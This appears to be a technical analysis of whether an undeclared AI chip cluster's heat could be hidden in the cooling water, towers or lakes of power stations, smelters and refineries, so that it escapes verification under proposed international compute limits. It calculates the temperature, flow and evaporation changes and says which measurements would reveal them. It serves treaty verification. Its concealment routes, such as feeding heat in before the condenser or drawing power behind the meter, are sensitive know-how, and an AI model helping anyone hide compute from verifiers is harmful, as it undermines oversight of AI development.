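# Hiding an AI cluster's waste heat in the discharge of a power station or factory

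## How much heat would a hidden cluster give off, and why might an existing discharge cover it?

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the computing anyone may use to train an AI system. Such agreements would need a way to find undeclared computing. AI chips turn electricity into heat, so another state could look for heat as one sign of them. But power stations, metal smelters, refineries and geothermal fields already release very large amounts of heat into rivers, seas and the air. Whether one of these sites could carry away the heat of an undeclared AI cluster without outsiders noticing depends mostly on the discharge's flow and temperature, and on how well people measure them.

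### What an agreement would limit

No such agreement is in force. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), which falls far short of a limit.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft text that shows what limits might look like. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that make up training) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. The ban would already cover models of the class of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent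 is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A hidden cluster, meaning a group of AI chips large enough to fall under the agreement but not declared to it, is harder to check than a declared data centre, which inspectors can visit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the absence of hidden data centres as a separate verification goal from checking what known data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare three jobs: making sure monitored chips are used within the rules, keeping new chips inside the monitored system, and finding existing chips outside it. They argue that the last job fails first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. The other two deal with chips that somebody already knows about, whereas a verifier (the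 state or body that checks whether parties keep the agreement) must first find a hidden cluster.

The number of untraced chips limits how large the problem can be. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

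A violator also doesn't need one big site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that developers will be able to spread a training run over distant sites, for instance 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. They conclude that tracking chips from the factory onwards is more likely to work than searching for secret buildings. That seems right as a first line of defence, but physical signs still matter because tracking does little about chips that went missing before it began.

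### From chips to megawatts

A cluster that draws 10 megawatts of electricity (10 MW electric) gives off almost exactly 10 megawatts of heat (10 MW thermal), because its computers do no lasting work on anything outside themselves. The energy used to switch transistors and charge wires ends up as heat in the chips. Fans and pumps move air and water, and friction turns that motion into heat too. The light leaving through fibre-optic cables carries away a negligible amount of energy. The labels matter because a power station's electric and thermal figures differ a great deal.

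An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW alone and about 150 MW with servers and network switches included, with 200 MW as a plausible high end for denser hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimate about 130 MW, based on Nvidia's server specification.

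Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite images and permits, finds that cooling and other building services bring a facility's total power to 20 to 50 per cent above that of its computing equipment (IT power). The table applies that range to the published figures, so the values in its last column are calculated rather than measured.

| Cluster | Published power of the computing equipment | Heat with 20–50% overhead |
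|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | about 6 MW electric (Scher and Thiergart) | 7–9 MW thermal |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 10 MW electric (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 12–15 MW thermal |
| 100,000 H100s | about 130 MW electric (Scher and Thiergart) | 155–195 MW thermal |
| SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, Memphis (1.11 million H100-equivalents) | 946 MW electric (Epoch AI) | 1,135–1,420 MW thermal |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana (818,000 H100-equivalents) | 1,037 MW electric (Epoch AI) | 1,245–1,555 MW thermal |

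The rows do not scale perfectly, partly because chips differ. Dividing Epoch AI's power figures by its computing figures gives about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 and about 1.27 at New Carlisle. With overhead, each H100-equivalent gives off roughly 1 to 2 kilowatts of heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore give off roughly 10 to 20 MW of heat, and one of 100,000 roughly 100 to 200 MW.

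Two things lower the actual heat output. Average consumption at the sites Epoch AI covers is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Chips also become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year, so each year's new chips give off over a third less heat for the same work. The amount of computing that fits under a detection threshold set in megawatts is therefore likely to grow.

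At the other end of the scale, a cluster at the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would give off 16 to 32 kilowatts, about as much as a domestic boiler. Detecting heat from a distance won't help enforce that threshold, but it can help find clusters hundreds or thousands of times larger.

### How a large plant gets rid of its heat

A steam power station boils water, drives the steam through a turbine, and then turns the steam back into water for reuse. The steam condenses in a heat exchanger called the condenser, where it gives up its heat to cooling water running through thousands of tubes. Typically, a third to a little under half of the station's heat input becomes electricity, and most of the rest leaves through the condenser.

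Sites handle warmed cooling water in different ways. With once-through cooling, a power station takes water from a river, lake or sea, warms it and returns it. Stations with less water available use cooling towers, which recirculate the water and cool it mostly by evaporating part of it, so the heat leaves in moist air. Others circulate the water through a cooling lake, often an artificial one, which releases heat to the air from its surface. Smelters, refineries and chemical works use versions of the same equipment. In every case, warmed water or moist air spreads from the point of discharge as a thermal plume.

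One formula covers the heat that a stream of cooling water carries:

heat = density × specific heat × flow × temperature rise

Density is the mass of a cubic metre of water, about 1,000 kilograms. Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree Celsius, about 4,180 joules. Flow is in cubic metres per second, and the temperature rise is the difference between the outflow and intake temperatures. Multiplying density by specific heat shows that one cubic metre per second of fresh water, warmed by one degree, carries 4.18 MW of heat. Seawater carries slightly less, and Teague and colleagues use 4.0 MW in their estimates for seabed data centres.

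A station that passes 50 cubic metres of fresh water per second through its condensers and warms it by 10 °C discharges about 2,090 MW of heat (4.18 × 50 × 10). These flow and temperature figures are round numbers for illustration, about what one would expect at a large nuclear unit.

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would give off between 0.5 and 1 per cent as much heat as the plant in the example discharges, and a cluster of 100,000 between 5 and 10 per cent. The idea is attractive because heat that would make a data centre in a field stand out from its cool surroundings is only a small addition to a big plant's outflow, and nobody knows exactly how much heat that outflow carries. If the flow figure in the example were wrong by 5 per cent, the heat figure would be wrong by about 105 MW thermal, the output of a cluster of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

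A cluster can also be too large to hide this way. A site like Colossus 2 would increase the example station's discharge by more than half, which is too much for a flow meter error to explain. So the clusters to worry about are those of a few megawatts to perhaps a few hundred, though this range depends heavily on the size of the host plant, the power station or industrial site whose discharge would carry the cluster's heat.

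### What the proposals expect from infrared

Most verification proposals mention thermal imaging, and the early ones are hopeful about it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call infrared "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres, because chips give off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart rate infrared satellites as highly feasible and usable within a year. Another reason they give is that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips never stop running. Scher and colleagues say that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents generally have distinctive thermal signatures.

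All of these arguments depend on the building standing out from its surroundings. Steady warmth is odd in a warehouse but expected at a power station running at constant output, so a verifier learns very little from an image that shows it there.

Baker and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the method. They list satellite and aerial images, including infrared, among fifteen supplementary mechanisms, which they consider either too narrow to meet any verification goal or open to circumvention even when well implemented. They think images could still help inspectors choose which sites to visit. They also recognise that a violator might disguise a data centre as another kind of facility, but argue that this would probably cost more and involve more accomplices, any of whom might talk. This is a reasonable point about cost and secrecy, but it leaves open whether the heat would show.

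There is little hard evidence on what satellites can do here. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that no public baseline assessment of the benefits and limits of satellite imagery for this purpose existed. It offers two case studies to start filling the gap, both of data centres whose owners had announced them.

### The 10 MW threshold, and why it may not carry over

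Koopmanschap and Barten find that without deliberate concealment, facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, and that detection gets much worse below that. With active concealment, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

The lower threshold rests on a single open study, a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It detected every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is limited evidence. One study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that smaller sites are safe from discovery, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in the open literature. They also say that active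 concealment is under-investigated and that it is very uncertain what is possible.

They base the threshold on cooling equipment, which they say makes a data centre conspicuous. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. A facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling.

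Cooling towers are normal at a power station, and the same 10 MW cluster built on its grounds may need few of its own if it shares the plant's cooling water. The feature behind the 10 MW threshold is then weak or missing. Clymer's test did not cover this case, so "detectable above 10 MW" can't be applied to it, though other signs might still reveal the cluster.

### Three things a violator would have to hide

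Searches of the research literature and the open web up to December 2026 found no study devoted to this route and no documented case of its use. The closest mention is in a table of evasion techniques by Wasil and colleagues. Its row on energy monitoring lists placing a data centre in a power plant, and its row on remote sensing lists pumping heat into a large body of water. They analyse neither. Teague and colleagues judge that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than sinking it in the sea, but their calculations are about the sea. The absence of known cases is weak evidence, since there has been no agreement to evade.

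Wasil and colleagues' two rows are about different problems, and it helps to pull them apart, along with one more that sits between them.

A cluster's heat is hidden if the extra megawatts do not stand out in the host plant's discharge. Whether they stand out depends on the size of the plant, how much its outflow varies from day to day, and the error of the verifier's instrument.

Hiding the source of the heat is easier in one respect, because the heat itself can stay visible. A verifier may measure a warm outfall accurately and still attribute all of its heat to the turbines or furnaces. To catch this, the verifier has to compare the measured heat with what the plant should give off at its declared output.

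Scher and colleagues point out that a large computing site needs heavy power lines, and that even public satellite images show the lines running to aluminium smelters and desalination plants. A cluster inside a power station could avoid the need for a new line by taking its electricity behind the meter, directly from the plant and before the meter that records what goes to the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a violator who generates power off the grid defeats the monitoring of utility records at any scale. But a station that diverts 100 MW of electricity to a cluster must either send 100 MW less to the grid or burn more fuel.

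## How much would a cluster change a power station's outfall or cooling towers?

The larger the flow of water, the less a given amount of extra heat warms it. The example station above passes 50 cubic metres per second, so it takes 209 MW of heat to warm the outflow by 1 °C. A 10 MW cluster would warm it by about 0.05 °C, a 100 MW cluster by 0.5 °C and a 500 MW cluster by 2.4 °C.

### A large station with once-through cooling

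The example's numbers are realistic. Rodgers's *Remote Sensing of Power Station Thermal Discharges*, a paper from the laboratories of Britain's former state electricity company, gives the same flow and 10 °C as typical for a station generating 1,000 MW. *Cooling Water Options for the New Generation of Nuclear Power Stations* (Turnpenny, Coughlan and colleagues, 2010), a study for the Environment Agency in England and Wales, calculates from the fuel instead and gives nearly the same heat, up to about 2,000 MW for a nuclear station of that size.

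Newer reactors use more cooling water. Turnpenny and colleagues list 57 cubic metres per second for the 1,117 MW electric AP1000 and 72 for the 1,600 MW electric EPR. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooling Power Plants*, an industry guide, gives about 90 for a 1,600 MW unit in Britain. An extra 100 MW of heat would warm seawater at these flow rates by 0.28 to 0.44 °C.

British cooling water is about 15 °C warmer in summer than in winter, according to Turnpenny and colleagues. That seasonal swing is far larger than half a degree, but it changes the intake and outflow temperatures together, so a verifier can remove it by subtracting one from the other.

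A change in flow still affects the temperature rise. If a station with four equal pumps switches one off and keeps generating, the rise increases from 10 °C to about 13.3 °C, a bigger change than a 500 MW cluster would cause. Turnpenny and colleagues say that generously designed stations can do this in winter, when the water is cold. Stations can also lose a pump by accident. *Keadby Variation* (Fernand, Fraiser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the temperature difference at the discharge went up after the gas-fired Keadby 1 station in England lost one of its two cooling pumps in 2022. The owner had to cut output several times to stay within its limits. A verifier with only that year's temperature record might have wrongly suspected a new source of heat.

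### A smaller gas-fired station

Most modern gas-fired stations are combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the hot exhaust to raise steam for a second. Much of the waste heat leaves with the exhaust gas, so these stations need about a third as much engineered cooling as other steam stations, according to the World Nuclear Association.

Applying that ratio to a 400 MW electric combined-cycle station gives about 280 MW thermal in the cooling water (2,090 × 0.4 ÷ 3). At a 10 °C rise, 6.7 cubic metres per second carry it away. The same clusters now make a much larger difference:

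- 10 MW adds 3.6 per cent to the heat and 0.36 °C to the outflow.
- 100 MW adds 36 per cent and 3.6 °C.
- 500 MW would add 18 °C, and is more than the station generates.

A 13 MW cluster here changes the outflow as much as a 100 MW cluster does at the large nuclear station. The 3.6 °C that a 100 MW cluster adds would also be hard to fit under a discharge permit. Saltend Power Station in Hull, for instance, may discharge water at no more than 8 °C above ambient, according to Arthian (2025), a consultancy working on a change to the station's permit. So among once-through stations, the plausible hosts for a cluster of 100 MW or more are the large nuclear and coal-fired ones. Many more stations could host a cluster of around 10 MW.

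### Where the heat joins the water

The calculations so far assume that the cluster's heat ends up in the outflow. Whether anyone would notice it depends on where the water temperature is measured. The four positions that matter are the intake, the condenser's inlet, the condenser's outlet and the outfall. The table shows calculated temperatures at each one for the large station, with a 100 MW cluster and intake water at 15 °C. For simplicity, these calculations assume that only the cluster and the condenser use the water.

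| Where the cluster's heat joins | Intake | Condenser inlet | Condenser outlet | Outfall | Total flow (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cluster | 15.0 °C | 15.0 °C | 25.0 °C | 25.0 °C | 50 |
| Before the condenser | 15.0 °C | 15.5 °C | 25.5 °C | 25.5 °C | 50 |
| Beside it, sharing the existing flow | 15.0 °C | 15.0 °C | 25.5 °C | 25.5 °C | 50 |
| Beside it, with extra water | 15.0 °C | 15.0 °C | 25.0 °C | 25.0 °C | 52.4 |
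| After the condenser | 15.0 °C | 15.0 °C | 25.0 °C | 25.5 °C | 50 |

If the cluster's heat enters the cooling water before the condenser, the temperature rise across the condenser looks normal, because the inlet and outlet readings go up together. The extra half degree shows only between the intake and the condenser inlet, which should be at nearly the same temperature. If the heat enters after the condenser, the extra half degree shows between the condenser outlet and the outfall.

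A branch beside the condenser needs 2.4 cubic metres of water per second to carry 100 MW at a 10 °C rise. If that water comes from the existing flow, the condenser gets 5 per cent less and its own temperature rise goes up to 10.5 °C. If the pumps bring in extra water instead, all four temperature readings stay the same and only the flow increases, by a little under 5 per cent. A verifier who wants to cover this case has to measure flow as well as temperature.

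Real stations have side branches. Turnpenny and colleagues write that about 90 per cent of the water goes to the condensers and the rest cools auxiliary equipment. In the example station, the rest is 5 cubic metres per second, which 100 MW would warm by 4.8 °C. This is ten times the change at the outfall, where the heat has mixed with the other 45 cubic metres per second. Verifiers would do better to measure the temperature of each branch where it rejoins the main flow than to rely on one very good thermometer at the outfall.

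### What a warmer condenser does to the turbine

Heat added to the cooling water before the condenser also reduces the generator's output. Steam leaves the turbine into a partial vacuum, which forms because steam shrinks greatly when it condenses. Warmer cooling water raises the condensing temperature and weakens the vacuum, so the turbine gets less work out of each kilogram of steam. Turnpenny and colleagues give condenser pressures of about 30 millibars with water at 14 °C and about 40 millibars at 19 °C, so half a degree of warming adds roughly 1 millibar.

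*Influence of cooling water temperature on the efficiency of a pressurized-water reactor* (2006) predicts a loss of about 0.45 per cent of electrical output for each degree the cooling water warms. *The influence of condenser cooling water temperature on the thermal efficiency* (Attia, 2015) gives 0.444 per cent for water between 15 and 30 °C. Both figures come from thermodynamic models. Comparisons between sites suggest a smaller effect. The World Nuclear Association says a plant on Turkey's Black Sea coast, where the water is 5 °C cooler, would produce 1 per cent more than the same plant on the Mediterranean, or 0.2 per cent per degree. *Warming climate likely to have 'minor' impact on power plant output* (2016) describes a Duke University analysis of operating data from coal and gas plants, which also found smaller losses than models had predicted.

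Turbine performance is a poor way to detect a cluster. A cluster that consumes 100 MW of electricity, placed upstream of the condenser, would reduce the example station's electrical output by only about 1 to 2 MW. In cold weather the loss may vanish, because below a certain pressure the steam leaves the turbine at the speed of sound and lowering the pressure further doesn't increase output.

The same effect also complicates verification. A reactor usually runs at constant heat, so any heat the turbine doesn't convert to electricity leaves through the condenser. If the modelled rate held over the full 15 °C between winter and summer, output would fall by nearly 7 per cent, and about 67 MW more heat would enter the water in August than in February. The temperature rise would grow by 0.3 °C even with no cluster on site. The station's electricity meter records the lost output, so a verifier can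 correct for this, but only with both the electricity and water temperature records.

### Which water is cold enough for the chips

A cluster can only give its heat to water that is colder than its own coolant. Until recently, that ruled out much of a power station's circuit. Chien, who directs the CERES Center for Unstoppable Computing, told Fortune (2026) that the industry standard for coolant is 30 °C. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, coolant can enter Rubin-generation servers at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C with the processors still at full speed. The coolant is a mixture of water and glycol in a closed loop. It would pass its heat to the host plant's water through a heat exchanger, so the plant's water would never touch the chips.

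Cooling water must be colder than the coolant to take heat from it through a heat exchanger. If we assume a 5 °C difference, 30 °C coolant needs water no warmer than 25 °C, and 45 °C coolant needs water no warmer than 40 °C. Turnpenny and colleagues give 5 to 20 °C as a plausible range for water entering a condenser, so with a 10 °C rise it leaves at 15 to 30 °C. British intake water is cold enough for either coolant all year. The outflow is too warm for 30 °C coolant in summer, but a Rubin cluster with 45 °C coolant could use it in any month.

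Sites with warmer water leave less margin for cooling a cluster. Gulf seawater at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates is about 35 °C, according to the World Nuclear Association. A 10 °C rise would bring the outflow to 45 °C, too warm even for Rubin. At Turkey Point in Florida, where cooling canals return the water to the plant, the regulator allows an intake temperature of up to 40 °C, which is about the warmest Rubin could use.

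A verifier can therefore no longer rule out the warm side of a power station's cooling circuit as too hot, at least in temperate countries. However, Nvidia says that before Rubin, liquid cooled only the main processors and air cooled the rest of the server, so a hidden cluster of H100s would still need cool air or chilled water.

The warm coolant could help reveal the cluster. Steam in a power station's condenser condenses at about 30 to 35 °C, and Turnpenny and colleagues note that the condenser water meets no surface hotter than that. A pipe at 50 °C feeding heat into that circuit would need an explanation, though auxiliary equipment can run hot too.

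Rubin chips may also give a violator less reason to borrow a power station's water. NVIDIA says that in favourable climates 45 °C coolant can shed its heat through dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators that evaporate no water. Chien thinks zero water use is unrealistic but agrees that the need for water falls a lot. However, the radiators would stand in the open.

### Cooling towers

Engineers describe a cooling tower's performance with two temperature differences. The range is how much the water cools as it falls through the tower. The approach is how much warmer the cooled water is than the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can cool water to in air of a given temperature and humidity.

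The formula for the range is the same as for the temperature rise in a river-cooled station. If the example station recirculated its 50 cubic metres per second through towers, the range would be 10 °C, and a 100 MW cluster on the circuit would widen it to 10.5 °C. Turnpenny and colleagues say that the range hardly changes with wet-bulb temperature. This makes it the more useful of the two measures for a verifier who knows the flow.

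The approach is a less reliable sign of the cluster because it also depends on the weather and the tower's condition. More heat raises it. If it rose in proportion to the load, a tower that normally cools its water to 8 °C above the wet-bulb temperature would return it 0.4 °C warmer with the cluster running. This is a rough estimate, since a tower's airflow also changes with its load. Ordinary maintenance has a much larger effect. When operators replaced the old wooden slats inside some British towers with thin plastic sheets, the returned water became 2.5 to 4 °C cooler. Slime and silt gradually reverse part of this improvement as they build up.

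A cooling tower has spare capacity for most of the year because its designers size it for warm, humid conditions, but that capacity can run out on hot days. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which normally cools its three units with river water, ran its six supplementary towers at full capacity for most of the summer of 2010. The World Nuclear Association reports that the plant still had to halve its output to keep the river below 32 °C, at a cost of about $50 million. The owner later spent $160 million on another, larger tower.

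A cluster would make such days worse. Once a station has no spare cooling capacity, every megawatt of heat from computers displaces a megawatt from the condenser. The example station produces 1,000 MW of electricity and discards 2,090 MW of heat, so making room for 100 MW of computer heat would reduce its generation by about 48 MW, on top of the 100 MW of electricity that the cluster uses. If, over several summers, a station cut its output more deeply than similar stations nearby, or started cutting at lower temperatures, that would be worth asking about. It would not be proof, because fouled towers and low rivers have the same effect. One documented summer at one plant is also weak evidence of how much spare capacity cooling towers generally have.

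### Evaporation and make-up water

Cooling towers also consume water, a further trace that once-through cooling mostly lacks. Evaporating one kilogram of water at tower temperatures takes about 2.43 megajoules. If all of a 100 MW cluster's heat went into evaporation, it would evaporate about 41 kilograms of water a second, or 3,600 cubic metres a day. Some of the heat warms the air instead, and if 85 per cent goes into evaporation, the figure is about 3,000 cubic metres a day.

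Plant figures agree with this quite well. According to the World Nuclear Association, each unit of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona evaporates 76,000 cubic metres of water a day. It generates about 1,290 MW of electricity and, at 33 per cent efficiency, discards about 2,620 MW of heat, so it evaporates 2,900 cubic metres a day for every 100 MW of heat. NVIDIA puts the water use of conventional tower-cooled data centres at 2.6 million US gallons per megawatt per year, or 2,700 cubic metres a day for 100 MW.

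At the same rate, the example station would evaporate about 63,000 cubic metres of water a day if it had cooling towers. A 100 MW cluster would add just under 5 per cent to that, the same share as it would add to the station's waste heat. The cluster would add 36 per cent at the 400 MW gas-fired station, which would evaporate about 8,400 cubic metres a day.

The station must replace more water than it evaporates. Evaporation leaves salts and silt behind, so operators continually drain off part of the circulating water, a step they call purging or blowdown. Make-up water has to cover both losses. How much that is depends on how concentrated the operator lets the salts become:

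purge = evaporation ÷ (concentration factor − 1)

The concentration factor is the saltiness of the purged water divided by that of the make-up water. Turnpenny and colleagues describe stations that purge about twice as much water as they evaporate, giving a factor of 1.5. There, a 100 MW cluster would need 9,000 cubic metres of make-up water a day. The World Nuclear Association's general rule is that make-up is 1.5 times evaporation, which corresponds to a factor of 3, and the cluster would then need 4,500 cubic metres a day. Palo Verde purges very little and has a factor of about 17, so the same cluster would need about 3,200.

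If the make-up supply did not increase, the extra evaporation would reduce the purge and make it saltier. With a concentration factor of 3, the example station's purge would become about 11 per cent saltier for 5 per cent more heat. At a unit like those at Palo Verde, which purges 4,700 cubic metres a day, an extra 3,000 cubic metres of daily evaporation would nearly triple the purge's salt concentration. A verifier could therefore check both water chemistry and make-up volume, since one of the two has to change. The calculation ignores the small amount of water that leaves the towers as droplets.

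A change of 5 per cent would be hard to spot in published data. Palo Verde's three units evaporate 228,000 cubic metres of water a day by the figures above, but according to the same guide the plant receives only 220,000. The difference of 8,000 cubic metres, which probably comes from rounding or from mixing peak and average days, is larger than the evaporation from a 250 MW cluster.

There is also no reliable benchmark for how much water a station should use. The Joint Environmental Programme (2019), a research effort funded by British power producers, finds that water use varies a lot between stations and over time at the same station. Stations that start and stop often to balance the grid can use more water per megawatt-hour even when nothing is wrong. A 36 per cent increase in evaporation at a small gas-fired station might stand out against the station's own history, but a 5 per cent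 increase at a large station probably wouldn't without metered data on output and weather.

### Cooling lakes

Where a station cools its water in a lake, some of the heat returns to the intake. Water typically enters a cooling pond at about 40 °C and goes back to the plant at 20 to 25 °C, according to Power Magazine. Extra heat warms the whole lake until its surface loses heat as fast as the lake gains it.

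How much a cooling lake warms depends mainly on its area. For fairly still water in summer, Turnpenny and colleagues give a heat loss of about 23 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. The cooling lake at the Midland gas-fired plant in Michigan covers 3.7 square kilometres, so a 100 MW cluster would raise its average temperature by 1.2 °C. Lake Anna in Virginia, which covers 52.6 square kilometres, would warm by less than 0.1 °C on average, with more of the warming near the outfall.

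In winter, the extra heat can also show as reduced ice cover on a cooling lake. Garrett, Casterline and Salvaggio, in *Thermodynamics of Partially Frozen Cooling Lakes*, measured ice on the Midland lake during the winter of 2008–2009 and reproduced it with a computer model. The plant normally puts 200 to 500 MW of heat into the lake. In the simulations, ice covered an average of 56 per cent of the surface with the plant's actual heat, 75 per cent with half of it and 20 per cent with twice as much. By interpolation, adding 100 MW to a load of 350 MW would reduce the cover by about 10 percentage points. The model's results varied by about as much with the assumptions about snow and sky, from 60 to 70 per cent, against a measured average of 64 per cent on the days with observations. So ice might reveal a cluster of several hundred megawatts on a lake of this size, but 100 MW would be a marginal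 case.

The returning heat also reduces the host's output, for the same reason as heat added before the condenser. At 0.2 to 0.45 per cent per degree, the 1.2 °C at Midland would reduce output by well under 1 per cent. Losses become serious where a lake is already close to its limit. *Implications of climate change on the heat budget of lentic systems* (Quijano, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) modelled Clinton Lake in Illinois and found that the station's summer capacity fell by 18 per cent in the worst climate scenario. On the coast, satellite images of the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts showed that discharged seawater could drift round to the intake (Multispectral Thermal Imager Project, *Thermal Discharge at Power Plants*). A thermometer at the intake would then read warmer than the open sea, so a verifier needs a second one outside the plume's reach.

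### Hosts compared

The table summarises the cases, and all the changes in it are calculated. The figures for flowing water use the same heat formula as before, and those for towers assume that 3,000 cubic metres of water evaporate per day for each 100 MW. The lake figures use the summer heat loss above and an evaporation rate of 20 kilograms per second per 100 MW, a European planning figure that Turnpenny and colleagues quote. Lakes lose less water to evaporation than towers for the same heat because more of the heat leaves by other routes. The once-through rows assume that the pumps bring in no extra water.

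| Host plant | Added heat | Change in water temperature | Change in water use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once-through, 1,000 MW electric nuclear | 10 MW thermal | Outflow +0.05 °C | No change in intake |
| | 100 MW thermal | Outflow +0.5 °C | No change in intake |
| | 500 MW thermal | Outflow +2.4 °C | No change in intake |
| Once-through, 400 MW electric gas-fired | 10 MW thermal | Outflow +0.36 °C | No change in intake |
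| | 100 MW thermal | Outflow +3.6 °C | No change in intake |
| Cooling towers, 1,000 MW electric nuclear | 10 MW thermal | Range +0.05 °C | Evaporation +300 m³ a day (0.5%) |
| | 100 MW thermal | Range +0.5 °C | Evaporation +3,000 m³ a day (5%) |
| | 500 MW thermal | Range +2.4 °C | Evaporation +15,000 m³ a day (24%) |
| Cooling towers, 400 MW electric gas-fired | 10 MW thermal | Range +0.36 °C | Evaporation +300 m³ a day (4%) |
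| | 100 MW thermal | Range +3.6 °C | Evaporation +3,000 m³ a day (36%) |
| Cooling lake of 3.7 km² (Midland) | 10 MW thermal | Whole lake +0.1 °C | Evaporation +170 m³ a day |
| | 100 MW thermal | Whole lake +1.2 °C | Evaporation +1,700 m³ a day |
| | 500 MW thermal | Whole lake +5.9 °C | Evaporation +8,600 m³ a day |

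## Would a smelter, refinery or geothermal field cover the heat better?

A power station loses most of its waste heat through one stream of water. Smelters, refineries and geothermal plants lose theirs by several routes, some of which can't cool chips. For example, furnace exhaust at well over 100 °C can't take heat from a coolant at 50 °C. The relevant figure for each host is therefore the heat it puts into cool water or a cooling tower, which can be a small part of its total waste heat.

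### Aluminium smelters

A smelter dissolves aluminium oxide in molten salt at about 960 °C and passes a large direct current through it. The current splits the oxide, and liquid aluminium collects at the bottom of each steel-shelled cell, or pot. A big smelter has hundreds of pots, wired in series in long halls.

Producing a tonne of aluminium takes about 13 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, a world average calculated from two sources. AlCircle's trade article *The geography of green aluminium* puts the industry's consumption at up to roughly 950 million MWh a year. *H1 2025*, from the metals news service SMM, reports output of 36.459 million tonnes in the first half of 2025. Dividing the annual consumption by twice the half-year output gives the average.

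Standard heats of formation imply that splitting the oxide takes about 5.6 MWh per tonne, which leaves the site as chemical energy in the metal. The other 7.4 MWh, or 57 per cent, becomes heat, and much of it keeps the salt in the pots molten.

An aluminium smelter making 500,000 tonnes a year would draw about 740 MW of electricity on average, of which 320 MW would be stored in the metal and 420 MW given off as heat. Most of the heat leaves in the hot gas that fans draw from the pots, or through the pots' shells into the hall's air. The split depends on the pot design.

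Very little of the smelter's waste heat needs water cooling. The main users of cooling water are the casting shop, where the metal solidifies, and the rectifiers, which turn the grid's alternating current (AC) into direct current (DC). Cooling the metal from about 700 °C removes roughly 0.3 MWh per tonne, or 18 MW at this smelter. If the rectifiers lose 2 per cent of the electricity, they add 15 MW. The total of about 33 MW thermal is 8 per cent of the smelter's waste heat. A 100 MW cluster using the same water would quadruple the heat the water carries.

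A smelter is a better match for a cluster's electricity use. Both run day and night, and a smelter already has heavy power lines. Some smelters vary their load to help the grid, but only within limits, because a pot freezes solid if it goes without current for too long. A 100 MW cluster would increase the example smelter's electricity consumption by 13 per cent.

This increase would show if a verifier could compare the smelter's electricity use with its metal output. At 13 MWh per tonne, 100 MW would make 67,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, so a smelter that bought the electricity without shipping the metal would have to explain the difference. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* defines two measures that could provide another check. One is the DC electricity that goes through the pots, and the other is the AC electricity that also covers the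 rectifiers and ordinary auxiliaries such as pollution control. A cluster on the smelter's supply would widen the gap between the two, because its electricity never passes through the pots.

The public data are too coarse for either check, so a verifier would need the smelter's own meter readings. Companies report to the institute voluntarily, and it publishes totals by region rather than by plant. It lists several countries, including Iran and North Korea, as not having reported their energy intensity, and its figures for China rely on estimates or sources outside the industry.

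A smelter is therefore much better cover for a power line than for warm water. A cluster there would need its own fans, radiators or cooling towers, which would look out of place. The exception is a smelter with its own power station, as some in the Gulf have. The power station would then be the host plant, and the smelter would only help to disguise where the station's electricity goes.

### Refineries

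A refinery boils crude oil to separate it into fractions, then treats those fractions in chemical units. One cracks heavy molecules into lighter ones, another rearranges molecules to raise the octane number of petrol, and others remove sulphur. Nearly every unit heats what goes in and cools what comes out.

The most detailed public account of where a refinery's heat goes comes from Gulf Oil's research company. It measured the energy flows at the Alliance refinery in Louisiana from 26 September to 6 October 1977, while the refinery was processing 214,636 barrels of oil a day. *Industrial Energy Use* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1983), a report for the US Congress, reproduces the results and calls them the only complete public analysis of a refinery's energy profile. The megawatt figures below are calculated from the study's values, which are given per barrel of oil.

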